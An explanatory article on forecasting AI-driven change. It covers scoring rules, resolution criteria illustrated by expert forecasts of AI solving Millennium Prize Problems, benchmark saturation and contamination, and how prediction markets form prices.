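# Forecasting AI-driven economic and technological change with prediction markets and expert judgement

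## What is forecast about AI and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI-driven change means putting probabilities or numerical estimates on what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how it will affect the economy. Governments, companies and researchers who work on AI risk rely on these forecasts because they have to commit money and effort years before they know the outcomes. The methods predate the current interest in AI and come mostly from weather forecasting, economics and the study of political judgement. They depend on forecasters giving numbers that others can check later.

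### Capability, adoption and effect

Some forecasts about AI concern what systems can do, such as whether they can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Others concern adoption, meaning how many firms and people use the systems and for how much of their work. A third kind concerns effects on output, jobs and wages.

Public debate tends to merge AI's capabilities with its adoption. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that any forecast of AI's economic effect is a joint forecast of how capable the systems become and how far they spread. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and gave them written scenarios of AI progress by 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and not adoption, since regulation,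 social norms or trouble fitting the systems into existing work could hold deployment back. Fixing capability in this way helped identify the sources of disagreement among experts, who differed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would improve. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, an essay against treating AI as an exception among technologies, also separates capability from deployment, which it describes as one link in a long causal chain from better systems to social consequences.

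Radiology is the standard example of a forecaster who was right about capability and wrong about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outdo them within five years, or ten at most. On reading images he was largely right. CheXNet, a model released the following year and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, can detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, as Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, recounts. A 2026 article in Knowable Magazine credits AI with matching or exceeding physicians' performance, and reports that radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026. (Clearance is only a loose guide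 to use.)

The number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). AI's ability to read scans did not have the expected effect on jobs for several reasons. Radiologists also consult with other physicians, monitor patients and in some cases perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster.

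A physician writing in The New Republic eight years after Hinton's prediction disputed its first half, denying that deep learning could do what a radiologist does. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis. His original sentence could refer to image analysis or to a radiologist's whole job, and "completely obvious" is not a probability, so no one can score the prediction.

### Where the forecasts come from

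Numerical forecasts come from several sources. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a rough probability. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect and combine probabilities without trading for money. Superforecasters are generalists with a verified record of unusual accuracy, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. Domain experts, such as AI researchers and economists, usually answer surveys. Models extend past trends, such as those in the computing power used for AI, or derive growth and employment from economic theory. Forecasts can vary a good deal by source. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in early 2026 markets and computing-based models centred on the 2030s for AI with roughly the general abilities of a human, while the latest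 large expert survey had a median of 2047, though for a differently defined milestone.

The practice of scoring expert forecasts owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces it to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed on fundamentals and began to wonder what "expert" meant. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 officials, professors, journalists and other specialists. Experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

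Tetlock writes in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their less well-known colleagues. Experts who reasoned from one big theory ("hedgehogs") did worse than eclectic ones ("foxes"), especially on long-range forecasts within their own field.

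People often overstate this result by citing it as proof that expertise is worthless for prediction. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) stress in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study was not designed to draw out the experts' best work. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

A second round of research added the incentives that the first had lacked. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid for a tournament in which competing teams made forecasts on roughly 500 questions about topics such as oil prices, naval clashes and changes of government. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. Each year it moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and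 called them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters' accuracy did not regress toward the mean from one year to the next, though some experts the project consulted had expected it to, as happens when success is due to luck. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

So forecasting skill exists and persists, at least on the kind of questions IARPA asked in its tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, these questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers picked questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Many of the most important claims about AI concern events a decade or more away, or have probabilities far below 10%, and the tournament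 offers little direct evidence about forecasting skill in either case.

### Scoring a probability

Words such as "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, which is why tournaments insist on numbers. The commonest way to grade the numbers is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, total confidence in the wrong answer every time earns 1, and a permanent 50% earns 0.25.

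The logarithmic score is the main alternative. It looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. Here are both for a forecaster with three settled questions:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.22 |
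| **Average** | | **0.18** | **0.51** |

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the second question, where the forecaster thought the wrong outcome was more likely. Readers need to know which formula a published Brier score uses before interpreting it. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so the same record would score 0.36. The IARPA tournament used that version.

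Both scores are what statisticians call strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance and considers what to report. If they report *q*, their expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The first term is zero when *q* is 0.7 and grows as *q* moves away from 0.7, so reporting 90% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. Many rules that seem natural do not reward honest reporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and would do best to exaggerate. The algebra differs for the logarithmic score, but honest reporting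 still gives the lowest expected score.

That argument assumes the forecaster wants a good score on average. Someone who cares only about finishing first in a large contest may gain by overstating their confidence, because extreme forecasts that happen to be right can outscore those of every more careful forecaster.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme forecasts differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty. The choice of rule therefore matters for rare, high-stakes events. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited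 data, so whoever compares forecasters has to pick the rule that suits the decision. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

A single average hides why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

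Computing miscalibration and discrimination starts with grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the frequency across all the questions. It measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Discrimination improves the score, so it carries a minus sign. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share *b* of the events happen, it equals *b*(1 − *b*), which is the score of someone who states the overall base rate every time.

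In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 30 turn out "yes". Ann gives every question a 30% chance of "yes". Ben gives 60 questions a 10% chance, and 6 of them turn out "yes". He gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 24 of them turn out "yes". Cara sorts the questions into the same two groups but is overconfident, giving the first group 0% and the second 80%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
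|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of no use to anyone who already knows the base rate. Cara scores better than Ann despite being badly calibrated. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a statistical paper on Murphy's method, offers a simple test of usefulness: discrimination should exceed miscalibration, so that the total score is below the uncertainty term.

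Improving calibration alone can make forecasts worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities of image-recognition models after training. On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its former level. But it also made the models worse at distinguishing between categories, so the Brier score more than doubled and the share of misclassified images rose from about 5% to 11%. When a group of forecasters is said to be "well calibrated", it is therefore worth asking how well they discriminate too.

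The uncertainty term also explains why scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only 5% of events happen, a person who forecasts 5% every time scores 0.0475. If half of them happen, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who discriminates as well as Ben scores 0.19, which is four times worse, even though only the second forecaster has any skill. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.134 for one AI model. That score means little without knowing that about 29% of the paper's roughly 1,500 questions resolved "yes", and that forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

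Adjusting for the base rate does not fully account for difficulty, because two sets of questions with the same share of "yes" answers can still differ in how predictable they are. Harford contrasts asking whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with asking whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, faces this problem because its superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer newer ones. Its operators correct for difficulty statistically but concede that the correction grows less reliable with time. Having everyone forecast the same questions on the same dates would avoid the problem.

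### How many questions it takes

Even when forecasters answer the same questions, it takes many of them to tell skill from luck. Each question resolves as yes or no, and a single outcome can't show that 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

Suppose a forecaster has said 60% many times, and the events in fact happen 70% of the time. How many settled questions would expose the error? The usual statistical standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance) and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real discrepancy (80% power). Under the normal approximation the required number is

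*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 180

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to those two standards. All 180 have to be questions to which the forecaster gave 60%. Checking every level from 10% to 90% for errors of ten percentage points takes more than 1,000. Precision is expensive too, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number: telling 70% from 65% takes about 700 questions. Gross errors show up much sooner, and a forecaster whose "90%" events happen only 60% of the time will usually stand exposed within 20.

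These counts also assume that the questions are independent, but many questions about AI share the same few causes. Even if they were independent, a forecaster with 20 forecasts at the 60% level resolving each year would need nine years to reach 180.

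## Turning a claim about AI into a question with an answer

A forecast can be scored only if everyone can check the outcome, and most claims about AI do not specify such an outcome. "AI will transform mathematics" does not specify an event, a date or a judge, so its supporters and critics can both claim to be right at any time. Forecasters avoid this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question.

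### From a claim to a question

Resolution criteria must specify an event, a threshold, a date, a source for determining the outcome, and a procedure for unclear cases. Each of these makes the question easier to settle but moves it further from the original claim. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys, specified all five when it asked about AI and mathematics in 2025.

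For the event, LEAP chose the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The list is public and fixed, so nobody can change it afterwards to suit a result. But the question leaves out most of the original claim, because AI could take over mathematicians' everyday work without solving any of the six remaining problems, or solve one without changing that work.

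The threshold sets how much of the work AI must do. LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, assistance counts if five mathematicians from the field would agree that AI's part of the solution is original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. The threshold reduces AI's contribution to a yes or no, so a proof in which AI did slightly too little counts the same as no proof.

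Cutoff dates have a similar effect, because a solution on 1 January 2028 counts as a "no" for 2027. LEAP recovered some of the lost information by asking about 2027, 2030 and 2040.

LEAP left the decision on whether anyone had solved a problem to the Clay Institute, so forecasters have to predict what the institute will announce, and only indirectly what AI will do. The choice of measure can distort a forecast more than this. In the same survey, LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, judging by their abstracts. Some panellists gave low numbers because they expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it, as they did with computers. The measured share could therefore be low even if AI had completely transformed research in these fields.

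Finally, the writer has to plan for unclear cases. A panel can vote, or the organisers can cancel the question or wait. On the play-money market site Manifold, the rules of *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* go by the date of public release and allow an extension if a proof's validity is still in doubt. Such provisions prevent deadlock, but forecasters also have to guess how the judges will use their discretion.

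### What the experts expected

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 50% or more and another quarter giving 10% or less.

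Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These panellists also noted that AI had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that computers can check proofs. They thought that modest improvements to existing language models would be enough, especially with specialised tools and human collaborators.

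Sceptics answered that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. AI systems were still solving fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Many sceptics thought that a solution would need new concepts that language models, which they saw as pattern matchers, could not supply. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

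The sceptics also relied on base rates, since mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/25)

Starting from September 2025, the formula gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The 2027 and 2030 figures almost match the experts' medians, although the formula doesn't account for AI and counts solutions by anyone. In effect, the median expert expected AI to make little difference before 2030.

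Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's research, thought a rate of one solution in 25 years was too high, because the problems had been open for about a century on average. If seven problems were each open for 100 years and one was solved, the chance of a solution to at least one of the remaining six is about 2% by 2027 and 4% by 2030. These estimates are too low, because the institute picked the problems in 2000 for being still open, so none of them could have been solved before then.

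Sceptics' most concrete argument came from the prize rules. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute can award a prize only if the solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed journal, two years have passed since then, and mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. A "yes" for 2027 therefore required a solution published by the end of 2025. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture was awarded more than seven years after publication.

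Mayland gave 2% for 2027 for this reason. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. His 2030 figure was about twice the median for both the experts and the other superforecasters. He suspected that some of them had never seen the statement, or that the prize rules had led them to give lower numbers. He said that when a question is loosely defined, 100 people may end up forecasting 100 different questions.

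### Two proofs in 2026

The Navier–Stokes problem was the first to be solved. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity (a point where the equations break down) in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof. The agents took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another AI model spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

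This result bears directly on LEAP's question because Navier–Stokes is one of the six problems, and the institute accepts either a proof that flows stay smooth or a proof that they can break down.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that Alpöge published no version for human readers because written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

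A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement.
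- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Few people had expected this so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days earlier the central estimate on Metaculus for when the hypothesis would be resolved was 2035, and that a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. The Metaculus figure probably overstates the surprise somewhat because, as *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date.

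Hassabis's forecast held up better than the sceptics' reasons for doubting it. A different company solved the problem that the press had linked to DeepMind. It did so 20 months after Hassabis spoke, only slightly later than he had suggested.

### The Clay Institute's position

The institute has not awarded a prize for either proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute concedes that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed. It stands by their principles, which it describes as correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and still sees value in an unhurried evaluation. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said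 only that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled".

The machine check therefore meets only part of what the institute asks for. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim to understand the Riemann proof or take responsibility for it. The objection doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it could delay general acceptance, which the institute judges partly by independent publications, conferences and awards. Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of several AI models, but the 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. OpenAI released a written paper along with its Lean code, so the Navier–Stokes proof may well reach a journal sooner.

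LEAP's question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly settle as "no", although AI has helped to solve two of the problems. A "yes" by the end of 2030 would require a qualifying outlet to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to act quickly. The institute could also change its rules, including the timetable, at its sole discretion, and it may decline to award any prize if it cannot settle who deserves the credit.

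### Other wordings, other answers

Other forecasters had asked about the same kind of event in different words. On Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Metaculus' stricter *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result.

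Three Manifold questions about AI and mathematics set different terms. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires a peer-reviewed paper or the Clay Institute's acceptance of a submission, and excludes any proof to which people added new mathematical insights. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* lists AI alone and human–AI collaboration as separate answers. *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* (2025) depends on when someone posts a valid proof found by an AI.

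| Question | Probability shown earlier | How the 2026 proofs would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| isinlor: next problem solved "by AI" | 38% (November 2025) | Yes on a plain reading, through Navier–Stokes |
| Metaculus: "operating independently", in a peer-reviewed journal | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 (June 2026) | Open; Navier–Stokes is the better candidate |
| Manifold: before 2030, no human insight | 31% (July 2025) | Open; Riemann fails, Navier–Stokes may pass |
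| Manifold: Riemann by 2028 | AI alone 3%, collaboration 8%, no proof 86% (October 2025) | "Collaboration" if a prestigious journal publishes in time, otherwise "no proof" |
| Manifold: one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 21% (June 2026) | Yes, if mathematicians accept the Riemann proof as an AI's |

Independence is the hardest condition to judge. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes choosing the two ideas to combine and steering the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That is too much human insight for Manifold's 2030 question. OpenAI's agents worked with far less guidance, but a strict judge could still reject both proofs. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

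Peer review mostly adds delay, but the delay can reverse a question's answer. The market on the Riemann hypothesis could settle as "no proof" even if a proof had been public for more than a year. Manifold's 2030 question has a different flaw. Read literally, it can resolve "yes" only through a journal, because the Clay Institute does not accept submissions.

Some of the gaps between these probabilities have causes other than wording. In July 2025, two Manifold markets with the same author and nearly identical criteria gave different probabilities for 2025–2029. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* showed 31%, and *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* showed 55%. The answer options may explain part of the difference. The market at 31% split the following two decades into four periods, while the other treated them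 as one, and people tend to spread probability across whatever options they see. Both markets were also small.

### What one event at 10% shows

If LEAP's 2027 question settles as "no", the experts' 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% will get 0.0004, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would help to produce a valid proof by then, the answer would already be "yes", and the same probabilities would score 0.81 and 0.96. Neither pair of scores is a fair assessment of the forecasters. Mayland chose 2% because of the waiting period, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what he expected of AI. The experts' 10% is the median of forecasts from some people who had studied the prize rules and others who had not.

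Suppose, generously, that the 10% was a forecast of the proof itself. A single "yes" would then be evidence that the experts are badly calibrated, though not proof. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 75% chance that the experts are well calibrated, and a 25% chance that they are so cautious about AI that events they rate at 10% happen 40% of the time. A "yes" is four times as likely in the second case, so the reader should raise the 25% to about 57%. A reader who trusted the experts more to begin with would end up with a lower figure.

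All 277 experts answered the same question, so their number does not make the test stronger. The two proofs are not independent surprises, since both depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models during 2026. Commentators also create a selection effect by remembering the unlikely event that happened and forgetting those that did not.

### Benchmarks as yardsticks

Benchmarks seem to avoid most of these difficulties, but they become outdated quickly, and a score has to keep the same meaning until the question settles. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually graded automatically, so a forecaster can ask what score the best model will reach by a given date, and no committee has to interpret the result. In late 2025, LEAP asked this about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting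 Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a benchmark of 2,500 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan et al., 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed to it. The organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, which partly explains why scores started low. The best score in early 2025 was 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for a model that could use tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

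Scores like that bring a benchmark close to saturation, the point where it can no longer separate good systems from better ones. Errors in the answer key make this happen sooner. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect system would score about 95%, so a question about when AI will pass 97% would not measure ability.

The question set can also change. Humanity's Last Exam now has an official refined version with 1,000 questions, so a forecast of its score is ambiguous unless it specifies the version and whether models may use tools. Resolution criteria should also name who runs the test, since companies and independent testers may set it up differently.

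Models may also have seen the test problems during training. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where many benchmark problems and their solutions are public. A model can then score well by recalling answers, so a forecast of rising ability can appear correct even if ability hasn't risen.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026, saying that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Together, these faults can let a model that remembers the official answer pass where a more capable model fails. Scores on the benchmark can still settle open forecasts about it, but they no longer measure what the forecasters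 had in mind.

Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to the claim it is meant to test. In August 2025, sceptics on LEAP's panel could point out that AI failed on more than 90% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but thirteen months later AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

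## Prediction markets: how prices form and how accurate they are

Once a question has clear resolution criteria, people can bet on its answer. A prediction market turns their bets into a price, which changes whenever someone trades. The two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars a month, according to an article in Asterisk (2026) by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. How reliable the price is as a probability depends on how it forms and what the question is about.

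### Contracts, order books and market makers

The basic contract, a Yes share, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening expects to gain by buying a Yes share for less than 70 cents. A No share pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. One Yes share and one No share together always pay $1, so their prices should add up to about $1.

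Most large exchanges use an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell. If one trader bids 62 cents for Yes and another bids 38 cents for No, the exchange takes both payments, holds the dollar until the question settles and gives it to the winner. Observers usually estimate the probability as the midpoint between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price. That midpoint means little when the two are far apart. If buyers offer 30 cents and sellers want 70, for example, observers would report a probability of 50% even though nobody is trading.

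An automated market maker always quotes a price from a formula, so a lone trader on an obscure question can trade without waiting for someone to take the other side. Polymarket used one until 2022, then switched to an order book, which Kalshi also uses (*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, 2026).

The best-known formula is the logarithmic rule of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. It keeps a running total

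*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold, and *b* is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays whatever the purchase adds to *C*. Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so that both prices are 50 cents and *C* is 100 ln 2, or $69.3. Someone now buys 50 Yes shares. *C* rises to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or $97.4, so the shares cost $28.1, about 56 cents each. The new price of Yes is

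e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.62

The buyer gains $21.9 if the event happens and loses $28.1 if it does not. These amounts are 100 times the change in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 50% to 62%. Under Hanson's rule, each trader in effect earns money for improving on the previous trader's forecast and loses money for making it worse.

The sponsor covers the difference and can lose at most *b* ln 2, here $69.3. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move but raises the sponsor's possible loss. With *b* at 1,000, the same shift would cost $281, and the sponsor could lose ten times as much. The formula extends to any number of outcomes by adding terms. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes pilot markets in which meteorologists and climate scientists used it to trade on a large two-dimensional grid of outcomes. An order book would work poorly there because few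 people would post offers for every cell.

### When the price is the average belief

A market's probability generally differs from the traders' average degree of belief. A Lowy Institute article calls this a mathematical fact, but there is a well-known exception, and whether it applies depends on how much traders stake.

Imagine 100 traders with $1 each. Forty think an event has a 90% chance, and sixty think it has a 30% chance, so the average belief is 54%. Suppose first that they all stake their full dollar to maximize expected winnings. The price then settles at 40 cents, where the forty optimists can buy 100 Yes shares with their $40 and the sixty pessimists can buy 100 No shares, at 60 cents each, with their $60. The price depends on how the money is divided between the two camps, not on how strongly each camp holds its view.

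Suppose instead that each trader maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way of modelling people who want their money to grow but fear losing it all. Each trader then stakes more the further the price is from their own belief. The optimists stake 78% of their money and the pessimists 44%, and the price is 54 cents, which equals the average belief. If some traders had more money than others, the price would be the average belief weighted by wealth.

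Real traders fit neither model exactly. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices discourage people from correcting small errors. Some people also trade to insure themselves. A programmer who fears losing work to AI might pay 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if that happens, despite thinking the chance is only 10%. Enough such buyers would push the price above anyone's estimate of the probability.

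Prices can also be accurate when the average trader knows little. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) describes research by Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors, who attribute the accuracy of prices to about 3% of traders. The rest mostly supply the money that this skilled minority wins. Some of the winners are now AI systems. One founder told Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

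### The cost of waiting

Long-dated questions have a problem of their own, even when everyone agrees on the probability. Suppose all traders give an event a 3% chance of happening within four years, safe bonds pay 4% a year, and Yes trades at 10 cents. A No share then costs 90 cents and will almost certainly pay $1, which looks like a bargain. But 90 cents in bonds would grow to about $1.05 over the same four years, while the No share's expected payout is 97 cents. Betting against the event starts to pay only when the price of Yes passes

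1 − 0.97/1.04⁴ ≈ 0.17

Buyers of Yes also have to wait for their money, and they gain only below 0.03/1.04⁴, or 2.6 cents. Between 2.6 and 17 cents, nobody who believes the 3% has a reason to trade in either direction, so a few enthusiasts can set the price. The range widens quickly with time:

| Time to payout | Lowest price at which buying Yes does not pay | Highest price at which buying No does not pay |
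|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 year | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 4 years | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 34.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to likely events. A contract on an event with a 97% chance of happening in four years can trade as low as 83 cents before buying it beats holding bonds. A long-dated contract can therefore trade near 15% when traders almost completely agree that the event will not happen, or near 85% when they almost completely agree that it will.

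An exchange can fix most of this problem by paying interest on the money in open positions. Kalshi began doing this in 2024, at a variable rate that started near 4%. Polymarket followed in 2025 with 4% a year on a short list of long-dated markets, including those on the 2028 US presidential election. Interest helps less when traders could earn more elsewhere. Without interest, someone who expects 10% a year from shares would bet against that 3% event only once Yes reached 34 cents, and people who expect a great deal from AI may well expect returns that high. Manifold uses play money, but its traders still have to decide whether to lock it up for years. Metaculus avoids the problem because it has no stakes.

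### Conditional markets and causes

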